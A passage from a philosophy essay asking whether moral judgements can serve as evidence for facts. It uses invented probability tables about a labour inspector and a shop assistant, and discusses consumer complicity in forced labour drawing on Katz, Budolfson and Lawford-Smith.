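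Nicholas Sturgeon replied that the wrongness of the act is relevant after all. Cline (2015), in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, explains the reply using a version of the example in which Jane watches Albert burn the cat. Since two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way, Albert's act could have been innocent only if he had done something else, such as pouring water on the cat to clean its fur. Jane would not have condemned that, so her judgement would have been different if the act had not been wrong.

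Harman could instead ask us to imagine that Albert burned the cat exactly as he did, but that this was not wrong. Jane would presumably still have condemned it. According to a handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009), Sturgeon grants this but points out that the physicist is in the same position. If vapour trails did not indicate protons but the physicist's theory still implied that they did, the physicist would still have "seen" a proton.

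The handout also mentions someone who hates children and assumes that any children having fun must be up to no good. This person would condemn the children whatever they did, so the condemnation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of what they did.

Harman and Sturgeon disagree about whether moral reactions are evidence for moral facts. They agree that when Jane sees Albert burn a cat, her moral reaction depends on what he did, which is the kind of fact that concerns us here. But it depends on this because she saw him do it. Even if Sturgeon is right, her reaction gives her no further reason to believe that Albert burned the cat. To give her one, it would have to be sensitive to something she had not already taken into account.

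### The oppressive regime

Sturgeon also argued that moral facts help to explain historical events. Pomona College's course notes *Reply to Harman* (2022) describe his example of slavery. Slavery was very old, but strong and widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and French- and English-speaking North America. Part of Sturgeon's explanation is that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America.

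If moral facts can explain events, they should also help us predict them. Barber adapts Sturgeon's idea with the example of an ancient regime, whose oppressiveness is some evidence that it did not last. He thinks we can "bracket" (leave open) whether the regime really was unjust, because its subjects' belief that it was oppressive supports the same prediction.

Some philosophers object to replacing moral explanations with psychological ones in this way. Cline notes that, plausibly, people in apartheid South Africa believed there was racial oppression because there was. Sturgeon adds that if we dropped moral explanations whenever we could find a replacement, we would also have to drop psychological ones, since physical events in the brain underlie every thought. Barber answers that morality is a special case. Some inferences from moral claims to facts seem reasonable and others, like the one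 about fish, seem absurd, and we need to explain the difference. A good explanation is that the reasonable ones work equally well without their moral part.

Barber also suggests separating the descriptive part of "oppressive" from the moral part. This would be easy on Pekka Väyrynen's theory, which Cline assumes but acknowledges is controversial. According to Väyrynen, words like "oppressive" do not contain an evaluation as part of their meaning. They convey disapproval because speakers and listeners usually share it. If so, a historian who calls the regime oppressive is describing how it used its power, and this description supports the prediction. Even if the theory is false, the historian can mention the forced labour, the taxes and the beatings instead.

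It is much harder to predict anything from a purely moral word such as "bad". A historian who learned only that a regime was bad would not know whether to expect a revolt, because its subjects may have suffered under it or may have loved it while it massacred their neighbours.

### The inspector's unease

People can react to things they have not consciously noticed. Suppose a labour inspector visits a clothing factory. The payroll is in order and the workers say they are content, but she feels something is wrong. She may be responding to the way the workers glance at a supervisor before they answer, or to how similar their answers are. If so, her feeling could vary with how the factory treats the workers, even though she has formed no belief about the glances or the answers.

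In his chapter, Harman distinguishes two senses of "observation". When you see the burning cat, your observation may be what you think, namely that the act is wrong, or it may be the event of your thinking it. Similarly, we can separate the inspector's thought that the workers are being wronged from the fact that she had this thought in this factory. The thought may be true or false, and she needs a reason to believe it before using it as a premise. But we can compare the fact that she had it with the facts about this and other factories.

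Suppose that she visits 100 workplaces and writes down, after each visit, whether she felt uneasy. She also records whether the workers' dormitory locks from the outside. Investigators who have not seen her notes then examine all 100 workplaces, using bank records and private interviews, and find forced labour in 30 of them. We can call these 30 bad and the other 70 good. The results, which are invented, are as follows:

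| Workplaces | Bad | Good | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| She felt uneasy | 24 | 21 | 53% |
| She did not feel uneasy | 6 | 49 | 11% |
| Dormitory locks from outside | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Locks from outside, and she felt uneasy | 18 | 9 | 67% |
| Does not lock from outside | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| Does not lock from outside, and she felt uneasy | 6 | 12 | 33% |

She felt uneasy in 24 of the 30 bad workplaces, or 80 per cent, and in 21 of the 70 good ones, or 30 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8 divided by 0.3, or about 2.7. Before she visits another workplace of the same kind, the odds that it is bad are 30 to 70. If she feels uneasy there, the odds become 24 to 21, which raises the probability from 30 to 53 per cent. Her unease is evidence that a workplace is bad, but almost half of the workplaces that make her uneasy will be good.

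Feeling at ease is evidence too, since it lowers the probability to 11 per cent. But the shopper's calm about the shirt is not evidence about who picked the cotton, because he has never visited a cotton field and would feel just as calm if prisoners had picked it.

The probability that a workplace is bad also depends on how common forced labour is. If only 3 workplaces in 100 were bad, the same likelihood ratio would raise the probability from 3 per cent to about 8 per cent. An inspector who moved from a region where forced labour was common to one where it was rare would be wrong to keep assuming that a workplace that made her uneasy had a 50 per cent chance of being bad.

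The rest of the table shows when her unease adds to what she already knows. If the dormitory locks from the outside, there is a 67 per cent chance that the workplace is bad, whether or not she feels uneasy. She feels uneasy in nine out of ten such places, good or bad, presumably because of the lock. Treating her unease as further evidence would therefore count the lock twice, like the guidebook in the pizzeria example. But if the dormitory does not lock from the outside, her unease raises the probability from 14 to 33 per cent. In this case, her unease seems to depend on something she has not written down.

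### How a hunch earns its weight

We know how reliable the inspector's unease is because investigators checked the workplaces in another way. She could not have found these figures by examining her feelings more carefully. If the investigators had relied on her impressions to decide which workplaces were bad, her unease would have seemed more accurate than it was. If they had checked only the 45 workplaces where she felt uneasy, they would have learned that 24 were bad, but not how many bad ones she had missed.

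The figures also apply only to similar cases. If the inspector starts visiting fishing boats, the signs she picked up on in factories may be missing or mean something else. Her unease might also come from dislike of the owners or of people with a certain accent, in which case it could be strong and sincere and still have a likelihood ratio of 1. She may be unable to tell, because by assumption she cannot say what caused the unease.

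This is consistent with Barber's claim that moral hunches as such add no evidence. The arithmetic would be the same if we replaced the inspector's unease with a bell that rang in the same 45 workplaces. A colleague who had no moral objection to forced labour could use her record just as well as she could. The example also fits the principle of mediated access, because the glances and the rehearsed answers are signs of forced labour whether or not anyone judges them morally.

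Moral concern can plausibly improve someone's ability to detect facts. An inspector who did not care about the workers might never have learned to notice their glances, so an admirer of White could object that the bell leaves out why the inspector is good at this. But we would still be relying on her record of detecting facts, not on the truth of her moral views.

The mother in White's example has no such record. To calibrate her feeling, we would need cases in which we had found out by other means whether something was a human being in the disputed sense, and nobody has any. We also cannot check Heller's conviction about drowning children against a sample of realities, some with other worlds and some without. We can give weight to moral hunches only on questions that we can also answer in some other way.

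### Reflective equilibrium and moral perception

Moral philosophers also rely on untested reactions, though usually to judge principles instead of facts. In one example from *Ethics and observation*, a doctor can save either one badly injured patient or five others. Saving the five seems right, which supports the principle that we should always choose five people alive and one dead over the reverse. In another, five patients each need a different organ, and the doctor could save them by cutting up a healthy person. This seems clearly wrong, so we have a reason to give up the principle.

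Reflective equilibrium generalises this. We compare our principles with our judgements about cases, and revise whichever seem less secure until they all fit together. Many of its defenders also believe that judgements support each other by fitting together. Barber argues that this makes moral immunity hard to explain. If our judgements about cases have some support of their own, and more when they agree with our principles, then the whole set should be able to count against a scientific finding. For example, the judgements that eating fish is permissible and that causing avoidable pain is wrong would together be evidence that fish do not suffer.

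Barber considers the reply that philosophers mostly use imaginary cases, which cannot conflict with findings about the real world. He answers that we use the same abilities to judge real and imaginary cases, and that our moral judgement also develops through real experiences, such as visiting an abattoir. So if judgements about imaginary cases have independent support, judgements about real ones must have it too.

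This does not follow in the way that Barber needs. When we think about Room 306, we judge that if a doctor were in this situation, it would be wrong to cut up the healthy patient. We can hold this judgement and use it against the principle without believing that any such hospital exists. A doctor who really faced the choice could have the same support for the same "if" judgement. But the doctor would also need evidence that the situation was real to conclude that it would be wrong to operate today, and the moral reaction does not supply that evidence. Reflective equilibrium is therefore compatible with moral immunity as long as we use it to test principles against "if" judgements. If those judgements conflict with one another, as Smart Alec's principles did, we should revise at least one of them instead of drawing conclusions about the world.

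Barber leaves open another defence of the method, which holds that our reactions to cases show us what our principles are, but not whether they are correct. He mentions Jeff McMahan's comparison with grammar, where we can often tell that a sentence is ungrammatical before we can state the rule it breaks. Barber finds it odd, but not incoherent, that we could be justified in holding principles whose content we have to discover this way.

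Other philosophers compare moral knowledge with perception. Some say that we can literally see that an act is wrong, others that we have a special moral sense, and others that emotions such as indignation are a way of perceiving moral facts. Barber argues that a capacity counts as perception only if it gives us independent evidence of what we perceive. If we had a moral capacity of this kind, we could use it to challenge scientific findings, as we could with the whiff. He exempts philosophers such as W. D. Ross, if they are read as treating moral intuition as an intellectual grasp of general principles and not a kind of sense.

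Barber's requirement could mean that moral perception must give us evidence of an act's wrongness that we did not derive from principles, or that it must do so without relying on how the non-moral facts appear to us. Only the second would let us check those facts. Similarly, we can hear that a tune is sad without working it out from rules about music, but only by hearing the notes, so the sadness is no extra evidence that the orchestra is playing. A listener who knows nothing about musical keys might still learn to tell from the sadness that a tune had moved from a major key to a minor one, but, like the inspector, would first need somebody to check enough of these guesses against the score.

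## Learning facts from other people's moral judgements

A colleague who has seen the labour inspector's record can learn something about a factory from her unease without going there. We make similar inferences from ordinary moral remarks. Diggin, whose paper *Ethical Evidence* appeared in *Synthese* in 2022, was once looking after two children, Spencer and Emily, who had a piece of cake to share. Emily ran out of the kitchen and cried that Spencer hadn't cut the cake fairly. Diggin believed her and correctly inferred that Spencer had cut it unevenly to take the bigger piece.

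He had reasoned from a moral claim to a claim about the sizes of two pieces of cake, and there seems to be nothing wrong with this. Diggin uses the example to argue more generally that moral claims can be evidence for or against factual ones whenever they meet the standards we apply to any other evidence.

### Why the cake inference is not circular

He couldn't see the cake from the living room. His only ground for thinking that Spencer had cut it unfairly was that Emily said so, and he could take her word for it without having any view about the size of the pieces. So when he inferred that they were unequal, he wasn't relying on something he had already assumed. The father who overslept would have felt that he should get up whether or not there was a bomb under his bed, but Emily would presumably have stayed in the kitchen if the pieces had been equal.

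Emily can't make the same inference. She judged the cut unfair because she saw that one piece was bigger. If she then argued that the pieces must be unequal because Spencer had cut the cake unfairly, she would be counting the same observation twice. Diggin accepts this. Whether we can use a moral claim to support a factual one therefore depends on how we came to believe the moral claim.

The inference could still be mistaken. Spencer might have cut two equal pieces and kept the one with all the icing, or Emily might think that the older child should get more. But Emily's judgement can be evidence without being conclusive.

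### Four assumptions about ethics

Diggin argues that moral claims are the right sort of thing to be evidence if we accept four assumptions, which he thinks practically all metaethicists share:

- We have moral beliefs, or something like beliefs, and they are typically true or false in at least a minimal sense.
- Moral truths vary systematically with factual ones, as supervenience requires.
- We have justified beliefs about some of these patterns. For example, we know that someone who cuts a cake unevenly for two people has, other things being equal, cut it unfairly.
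- Something explains the patterns. Moral realists can say that the cut was unfair partly because it was uneven. Anti-realists can say that the uneven cut explains the unfairness only together with our attitudes to sharing.

He then applies two accounts of evidence. The first, from Timothy Williamson, is the familiar probabilistic one, on which evidence for a claim is whatever makes it more probable. A listener might at first think it unlikely that Spencer cut the cake unevenly. But an uneven cut is quite probable given that Spencer cut the cake unfairly, so the moral claim is evidence for the factual one. Supervenience alone is not enough for the listener to draw this conclusion, because he also has to know which facts matter to fairness.

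On the explanatory account, P is evidence for Q if Q is part of the best explanation of why P is true. Explanations are judged by virtues such as simplicity, coherence and depth. The fact that the cut was uneven is part of the best explanation of why it was unfair, so its unfairness is evidence that it was uneven. Harman and Sturgeon disagreed about whether moral facts explain anything, but their dispute doesn't matter here, because a non-moral fact explains a moral one.

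Basl and Coons could accept all of this, since they object only that our grounds for moral claims never give us new grounds for factual claims. Diggin therefore needs Emily's report as well as his four assumptions.

### From wrongs to wrong-makers and from virtues to conduct

The cake inference goes from "unfair" to "probably unequal". Diggin describes two similar inferences. A child who learns at school that littering is wrong may infer that it probably has some feature that would help to make it wrong, such as harming animals. And someone who learns from a reliable news source that a politician is especially virtuous may infer that the politician is unlikely to take bribes.

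The inference about the cake is stronger than the one about litter. A cake can be cut unfairly between two children in only a few ways, and most of them involve the size of the pieces. But an act can be wrong for many reasons, so the child could just as well infer that litter is ugly, or that somebody else has to pick it up. To infer that litter harms animals, the child must already know something about what it does to them.

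A more specific word, such as "honest", would also support the prediction about bribes better than "virtuous", which might refer to courage or generosity. As with the oppressive regime, a reader who knew what the politician had done could make the prediction without the moral word, but the word is a useful summary for everyone else.

### Does someone in the chain have to know the facts?

Barber, who thought that God's advice could be evidence that the pizzeria was open, applies the same reasoning to eating fish. If God convincingly told you that eating fish is permissible, that moral claim could then refute studies of fish pain. Diggin objects that this example makes reliable moral testimony sound supernatural, even though a child with a grievance can provide it.

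Basl and Coons similarly concede that if a reliable person tells you that you ought to save Sally, you may be justified in inferring that you can. They add that "someone, at least, must have had independent access" to the facts about what you can do.

Diggin replies that this makes no difference to the hearer. Emily had to see the cake before she could judge the cut, but he learned something from her judgement without having to see it himself. This is right, but it does not conflict with the principle of mediated access. Emily's outcry is a sign that she got the smaller piece, whatever we think about fairness. A visitor with no moral opinions could draw the same conclusion if they had noticed when Emily usually shouts.

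This suggests that the evidence is the fact that Emily complained, and that the unfairness of the cut is not part of it. Diggin considers a version of this objection and answers that it would apply to all testimony. If a friend tells you that it is raining, we could equally say that your evidence is only that your friend said so. This is a good defence of treating moral and non-moral reports alike, but it doesn't show that moral claims let us learn facts that nobody could have discovered without them.

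Diggin also considers the subtler objection that one person can learn a fact from another's moral judgement but a whole community cannot, because some of its members must have known the fact already. Suppose a marine biologist who thinks it wrong to cause animals avoidable pain tells a neighbour that it is fine to eat fish. The neighbour learns something about fish, or at least about what the studies show, but the biologist's colleagues, who have read the same studies, learn nothing about fish.

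One of his answers is that the people who know may be outside the scientific community. He cites Elizabeth Anderson's historical work on slavery. According to Anderson, the knowledge that slavery was wrong came mainly from people at risk of enslavement, while European scientists and intellectuals still believed it was permissible. If scientists had listened to these people, they could have learned from a moral judgement that did not depend on the scientists' own beliefs about the facts.

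His other answer is that moral knowledge may have no identifiable first source. Diggin believes that persistent racial inequality of wealth in the United States is unjust. He absorbed this belief from many people rather than inferring it from all the relevant facts. Those people had absorbed it from others in the same way, and he thinks nobody at any stage made that inference. He does not try to say where the original support for the belief comes from.

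This answer shows that no single person has to know everything. One person may know what a family earned, another that a bank refused it a loan, and a community may reach a verdict that depends on both. But some people must have contributed what they knew. If nobody had, the community would have held the same belief whatever the facts were, so its belief would not be evidence about them. In the example of slavery, the people at risk of enslavement had plenty of first-hand knowledge. Basl and Coons should therefore require only that some people together had access to the facts, and their point still holds with that change.

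It can also be hard to tell how much evidence supports a belief that spreads in this way. Diggin says that the process contains feedback loops. Suppose the shopper once told a friend that these shirts were fine to buy, and the friend told a neighbour, who now reassures the shopper by repeating his own opinion to him. Likewise, ten people who all got their view from the same newspaper column give him little more evidence than the column itself.

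### Should we take anyone's word on a moral question?

Many philosophers find it odd to accept a moral view because someone else holds it. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) gives the example of someone wondering whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody objects if you take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but it seems important to make up your own mind about whether eating them is wrong. Hills calls a moral statement that comes without reasons "pure moral testimony". If we could never gain justified beliefs from it, the cake inference would fail at its first step.

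Hills finds the arguments for this conclusion unconvincing. One argument is that we cannot learn a moral truth from testimony because we can't understand it without knowing the reasons for it. But we can understand the statement that a remark was unkind without knowing why it was. Another argument is that moral experts are too hard to identify. Hills answers that we only need someone who is right about the question at hand, not about every moral question.

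Hills's own view is that people who rely on pure moral testimony lack moral understanding, which includes the ability to explain why an act is right and to judge similar cases. This matters because we ought to act for the right reasons. Kant's shopkeeper gives customers the right change purely out of self-interest, so he does the right thing for the wrong reason. Someone who gives the right change only because a friend said to may have better motives, but Hills thinks this act also lacks moral worth, because the person is not responding to what makes it right. McGrath, in *Skepticism about pure moral deference*, defends a similar explanation of why pure moral deference seems odd. *The New Puzzle of Moral Deference* (2020) objects that such explanations would also count against relying on intuition, which few people find odd.

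Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that there is any general problem with relying on moral testimony. In one example, Tom and Sara are planning their wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are richer than hers, to pay more. They worry that self-interest might bias them, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. This seems sensible. Sliwa thinks that cases that do seem odd have some other fault. If a man beside a lake phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child, we are disturbed that he needs to ask. If Eleanor takes one friend's word that eating meat is wrong, her mistake is to expect an arbitrary friend to be reliable on a question that divides thoughtful people. She would make the same mistake if she relied on one expert to tell her whether a painting was a Monet when experts were divided.

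Most of this dispute concerns how we should act and what kind of people we should be, not whether someone's verdict can be a clue to the facts. Even if you ought to make up your own mind about eating meat, you may learn something about farms from the verdict of a friend who has worked on one. Diggin points out that critics of moral testimony generally think its problems are practical and accept that it can give us justified moral beliefs.

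*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces our suspicion of moral deference to the oddity of deferring to someone who is no better placed to know than we are. Sliwa's point about controversial questions also concerns reliability. Both are reasons to doubt a person's moral view, but they have less force against a factual conclusion drawn from it. Suppose a strict vegetarian tastes the soup at a party and says that it would be wrong to eat it. If you know her moral standard, you can infer that there is meat in the soup, even if you think she is mistaken about the ethics of eating meat.

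Tom and Sara are in the opposite position. They already know what everyone earns and has offered to pay, so they learn nothing about money from their friend's verdict. Diggin notes that we can draw further moral conclusions from a moral report if we know the relevant facts, and factual conclusions if we know the relevant moral principles.

It is harder to learn from a moral verdict when we are unsure both what happened and what the speaker counts as wrong. Hills quotes Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but often fails to recognise it. If women he trusts tell him that a man is sexist, Peter may not know whether they mean something he didn't see or something he saw and thought harmless. He could learn what the women count as sexist by comparing their judgements with conduct he has witnessed, and then use their judgements to infer what other men had done in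 his absence.

### Working back from blame and praise

People readily infer facts from other people's moral judgements. In *Inference from social evaluation* (Davis, Allen and colleagues, 2025), 50 adults read short stories in which one person blamed two others unequally. In one story, Andrew, George and Amanda get a failing grade for a group project, and Andrew blames George more than Amanda. Participants then said who had tried hard, or who hadn't. For other stories, they said which person was more able to help, knew more, acted on purpose or was a closer friend. On average, participants chose the person the researchers had predicted in 13.16 of the 15 stories, compared with the 7.5 expected from guessing.

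Davis and colleagues explain these inferences with Bayes' rule. Listeners consider how likely the speaker would be to assign blame this way under each possible version of events. Suppose George and Amanda are equally likely to be the one who made little effort. If the chance that Andrew mainly blames George is 0.8 when George made little effort and 0.3 when Amanda did, then hearing Andrew mainly blame George raises the probability that it was George from 0.5 to about 0.73.

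In another of their experiments, a character collects a coffee for a co-worker on the way to the office. Participants learn how much praise the character received, then choose which of two possible routes the character took. In the researchers' model, praise depends on the extra effort that the favour required. If the route through the coffee shop takes 23 units of effort and the direct route would have taken 13, the favour required 10. A long walk brings little praise if the shop was on the way. The model predicted participants' inferences well. So we can infer from high praise that the character made a long detour, but not that the whole journey was long. In general, a verdict is evidence only about the facts that are relevant under the speaker's standard.

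These experiments show that people agree on how to infer facts from blame or praise, but not that they would get the facts right, because the stories about the coffee and the failed project were invented. Participants also had no particular reason to doubt that Andrew knew how hard his partners had worked or that he meant what he said. In real life we may have to consider the speaker's motives. Davis and colleagues describe research by Setayesh Radkani and Rebecca Saxe on punishment. If we know that a punisher cares about justice, we can infer that the act was probably wrong. If we know that the act was not wrong, we may infer that the punisher wanted to cause harm.

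### When a moral assurance is informative

Now suppose the shopper asks an assistant about the shirt, and she tells him it is fine to buy. This is a moral assurance, a statement from a person, a seller or a certificate that an act is acceptable. For it to be evidence that prisoners didn't pick the cotton, she must be more likely to give it if they didn't than if they did. To find out when she would be, we can ask what would make her equally likely to give it in both cases.

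She may not know who picked the cotton, and if she has never thought about it, she will call the shirt fine either way. We can learn from her judgement even if she has never visited the fields, because she may be repeating what an inspector told her, but somebody must have found out who picked the cotton.

Or she may know that prisoners picked the cotton and not count that as a reason against buying the shirt. The shopper therefore has to know what standard she applies. If she thinks any legal purchase is fine, he can infer at most that the sale is legal. If she thinks it wrong to buy clothes made by anyone on very low wages, he can infer more from her assurance than if she objects only to forced labour.

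Even if the assistant knows the facts and objects to forced labour, she might say the same thing whether or not it was used, perhaps because the shopper has already paid and she doesn't want to embarrass him. Emily's complaint would be equally uninformative if she shouted "unfair" every time Spencer picked up a knife. For the assistant's words to be informative, it would be enough that she said nothing when she knew of forced labour, provided the shopper did not take her silence for approval.

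The person making the judgement may also be insincere. A seller who wants to sell a shirt has a reason to call it morally fine whatever he believes. His assurance can even be evidence of the opposite. If he brings up the ethics of his cotton only when journalists have been asking about it, a shopper who hears him do so should become more suspicious.

So an assurance normally carries information when the speaker knows the facts, applies a standard that the hearer knows, is sincere, and would have spoken differently if the facts had been different. The last condition is the decisive one. Suppose the assistant knows nothing about cotton and reads her assurance from a card, which head office withdraws whenever its auditors find forced labour. She applies no standard of her own and may not believe what she reads, but the shopper can still learn something from it, because he is relying on the auditors'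 knowledge and on the rule that head office follows.

An accusation is usually easier to learn from than an assurance. A speaker may need only one fact to know that a purchase is wrong, but she must be able to rule out every serious objection to know that it is fine. The assistant may have checked the dye and the wages in the sewing factory but not asked who picked the cotton, and the shopper can't tell this from the word "fine". He would do better to ask her who picked the cotton and how she knows.

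## A worked case: buying goods that may involve forced labour

Suppose the assistant is busy and the shopper has to settle the matter alone. His friend has just said that buying the shirt would make him complicit, which means wrongfully involved in a wrong that someone else commits. He replies with a fuller version of the argument he began with:

- It is fine for me to buy this shirt.
- If forced labour went into it, buying it would make me complicit in forced labour, and that would not be fine.
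- So no forced labour went into it.

At first he assumed that buying the shirt would be wrong if forced labourers had picked the cotton. Now he gives a reason, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a good one. The disagreement matters even if he never resolves it, because someone who doubts that buyers are complicit can think the purchase is fine whoever picked the cotton.

### Does buying a shirt make you complicit?

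Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, starts from conditions that Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin proposed in a 2013 book. You are responsible for complicity if you voluntarily do something that contributes causally to another person's wrongdoing, and you know, or should know, that the other person is doing wrong and that your act contributes to it. On this account there is always a moral reason not to be complicit, but other reasons can outweigh it.

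Katz compares two shoppers. Aisha finds Bob selling embroidered dresses from a cart, and Bob tells her that his slaves, many of them children, make the dresses. If she buys one, Bob will probably notice the extra income, which will help him carry on. Carla finds similar dresses at Big Box, a national chain, and learns online that child slaves made them. Many people think that Carla would be complicit too if she bought one. But Big Box expects its sales to fluctuate and expects to throw some dresses away, so it will order the same number whether or not she buys one, and it is hard to see what she would contribute.

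Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan answer that a company can ignore one customer but not thousands. Suppose Big Box orders another 10,000 dresses each time it sells 10,000. Carla then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering an order for 10,000 more. On average, her purchase leads to one more dress, just as if Bob had made it to order for her.

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues that this calculation is invalid. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour to burn. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 5,000 more the next month. For one purchase to add one shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being number 18,001, and Richard's sales record shows that the chance is far smaller. If it were one in ten million, say,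 a purchase would add an average of 0.0005 of a shirt.

Budolfson thinks that supply chains for many real products have similar slack. He adds that this also casts doubt on the charge of complicity. If one purchase doesn't change a producer's output, it doesn't change the producer's revenue either, so the buyer doesn't support the producer in a way that benefits it. This is more plausible for the cotton farm than for the shop, which receives the shopper's money directly.

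A blog post, *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), replies that the strongest arguments of this kind would excuse the group as well as the individual. If there is so much slack that one person has no real chance of affecting production, a realistic number of boycotters may have no real chance either. In that case, there is no need to explain why buying the goods would be permissible for each person but wrong for the group.

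Katz accepts that Carla makes no difference but argues that she still contributes. Suppose 10,000 strangers each throw a rock at a man, all the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. He would have died without any particular thrower, yet it would be strange to say that none of them helped to kill him. Similarly, if a measure needs three votes and gets four, each of the four voters helped to pass it. Carla may be the 1,000,001st customer of a chain that would keep selling slave-made dresses even if it had only 10,000 customers, but she still helps to sustain the trade. This view also avoids the awkward result that Aisha could escape complicity by buying her slave-made dress from Big Box, where her purchase makes no difference, instead of from Bob.

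The difficulty is that Carla's contribution is tiny. Lepora and Goodin measure how wrong an act of complicity is by multiplying the badness of the main wrong by the size of the contribution, and Katz admits that the result may be small even when the main wrong is slavery. Katz therefore looks for reasons that do not depend on consequences, such as Carla's integrity and the disrespect she shows the slaves by buying a dress she knows they made.

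How much these reasons matter depends on what else is at stake. Suppose Carla could buy an equally good dress made by well-treated workers. If it costs the same, Katz thinks buying from Big Box would be wrong. If it costs three times as much, and Carla has a low income and needs a dress for her daughter's first day at school, buying from Big Box may not be wrong overall. If it costs three times as much and she can afford it, Katz leans towards saying she should pay, but is less certain.

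Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice*, applies the same account to people who buy clothes regularly. If each purchase has a 1 in 100 chance of helping to trigger an order, someone who makes 100 purchases can expect to have been complicit once on average, and has about a 63 per cent chance of having been complicit at least once. Budolfson would say that 1 in 100 is far too high. But Lawford-Smith also describes a form of complicity that does not depend on triggering an order. If a friend tells you about a racist remark he made on holiday and you let it pass, you overlook a past wrong. People who know about sweatshops and buy the clothes anyway may do the same, unless they have a better reason for buying, such as a very tight budget.

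This raises a problem for the shopper's bridging claim that is separate from thresholds. Somebody has already picked the cotton by the time he sees the shirt, so his purchase can contribute only to what the supplier does next. If the supplier has since stopped using forced labour, the shopper may contribute to none by buying old stock made with it. But Katz accepts that Carla may be complicit even if she buys an ethically sourced product from Big Box, because her money also supports the rest of its business. So whether a shirt was made with forced labour doesn't settle whether buying it contributes to forced labour.

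### How the purchase could be fine anyway

Even if the shopper is right that the purchase is fine, the shirt may have been made with forced labour. His contribution to that labour may be too small to matter, or his need for a cheap shirt may outweigh it. He may also have had no way of knowing how the shirt was made.

Katz gives an example of this last kind. Carla buys a dress from FairClothing, a website that claims to sell fair-trade goods but is a scam that resells Big Box dresses at twice the price. Katz's intuition is that Carla is not complicit, although her money helps Big Box as much as it would have otherwise, and that she becomes complicit only if she finds out and keeps buying. If she reasoned "I am not complicit, so no slave made this dress", she would be drawing a false conclusion from a true premise.

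The shopper can't rely on this excuse for long. The condition covers what he should have known as well as what he did know, and his friend has shown him a shipping record. If he dismisses the record because he is sure the purchase is fine, he is ignoring evidence he ought to consider, which weakens his own case that it is fine. Lawford-Smith considers knowledge the most vulnerable part of the case against consumers, because companies go to great lengths to hide how they produce things. But this secrecy is a weaker excuse for people who refuse to look than for people who cannot find out.

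Suppose the shopper is 95 per cent confident that the purchase is fine, but only 50 per cent confident of the bridging claim after reading Budolfson. To be consistent, he must be at least 45 per cent confident that no forced labour went into the shirt. If he was already 80 per cent confident of this before he thought about ethics, his argument gives him no reason to be more confident.

### "It is wrong, so it must do harm"

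The friend could make the opposite mistake. If the friend is sure that buying the shirt is wrong, they might conclude that the purchase must cause somebody to suffer. This inference depends on the bridging claim that an act is wrong only if it makes somebody worse off.

Budolfson's textbook chapter *Consumer Ethics, Food Ethics, and Beyond* gives a reason to reject that claim. Watching child pornography is plausibly wrong even if the viewer downloads it for free and nothing outside his home changes as a result. Katz's rock throwers also act wrongly, even though the man would still have died if any one of them had not taken part. The friend may therefore be right that buying the shirt is wrong but mistaken about the effects of buying it.

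To find out whether one purchase affects production, the friend would have to study how companies decide what to produce. Budolfson does this for American beef. He argues that ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly based on their land, finances and feed costs, so a tiny change in the price of cattle would hardly affect herd sizes. He may be wrong, but moral disapproval of eating beef would not show that he was.

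It also doesn't follow that a purchase is fine just because it makes no difference. Budolfson discusses a coffee shop whose managers force their staff to work on Thanksgiving. He thinks it is all right to go there, especially if you leave a decent tip, but only after considering what else might make it wrong. To the charge of complicity he replies, among other things, that it would apply to nearly everything. Even breakfast cereal depends on energy and transport that people provide in unethical ways, and it would be absurd to conclude that nobody may buy cereal.

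This reply has the same form as the shopper's argument, since it goes from "it is fine to buy cereal" to denying something that would make it wrong. But Budolfson rejects a moral principle about complicity. He doesn't draw a factual conclusion, such as that the cereal company's lorries run on clean fuel.

### What an assurance is worth

The shopper asks the assistant whether the shirt is all right to buy, and she says, "It's fine." Some invented numbers show how much his conclusion should depend on what she knows and what she objects to.

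Suppose forced labour went into 20 per cent of shirts like this one, or 200 in every 1,000. An informed assistant who objects to forced labour approves 10 per cent of the shirts made with it and 90 per cent of the rest. She therefore approves 20 shirts made with forced labour and 720 made without it. If she approves this one, the chance that forced labour went into it is 20 in 740, or 2.7 per cent.

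An uninformed assistant approves 90 per cent of shirts, whoever made them. She approves 180 bad shirts and 720 good ones, so the chance that an approved shirt is bad is still the 20 per cent the buyer started with. A third assistant knows the facts but objects only to the very worst treatment. She approves 80 per cent of the bad shirts and 95 per cent of the good ones, which lowers the chance only to 17.4 per cent.

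| Assistant | Approves if forced labour was used | Approves if it was not | Chance of forced labour if she approves | Chance if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 10% | 90% | 2.7% | 69% |
| Uninformed | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Informed but permissive | 80% | 95% | 17.4% | 50% |

The last column shows that the permissive assistant is more useful when she objects. She rarely objects, but when she does, the chance of forced labour rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

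All three assistants use the same words, so the shopper may not know which kind he is talking to. If he thinks she is equally likely to be informed or uninformed, he should expect her to approve half of the bad shirts and 90 per cent of the good ones. Her approval then lowers the chance that a shirt is bad to about 12 per cent. This is higher than the straight average of 2.7 and 20 because the uninformed assistant approves more shirts, so an approval makes it more likely that she is uninformed.

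Suppose the shopper finds a website that also approves the shirt. If the assistant and the website had investigated separately and were equally reliable, the two approvals would lower the chance of forced labour to 0.3 per cent. But if both repeat the result of the same audit, the website adds no evidence and the chance is still 2.7 per cent. By counting the audit twice, the shopper would make the risk look about nine times smaller than it is.

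### The certificate in Karachi

These figures assume that an informed person would approve a bad shirt only one time in ten. In practice, shoppers and shops usually get their information from inspectors, who can be wrong.

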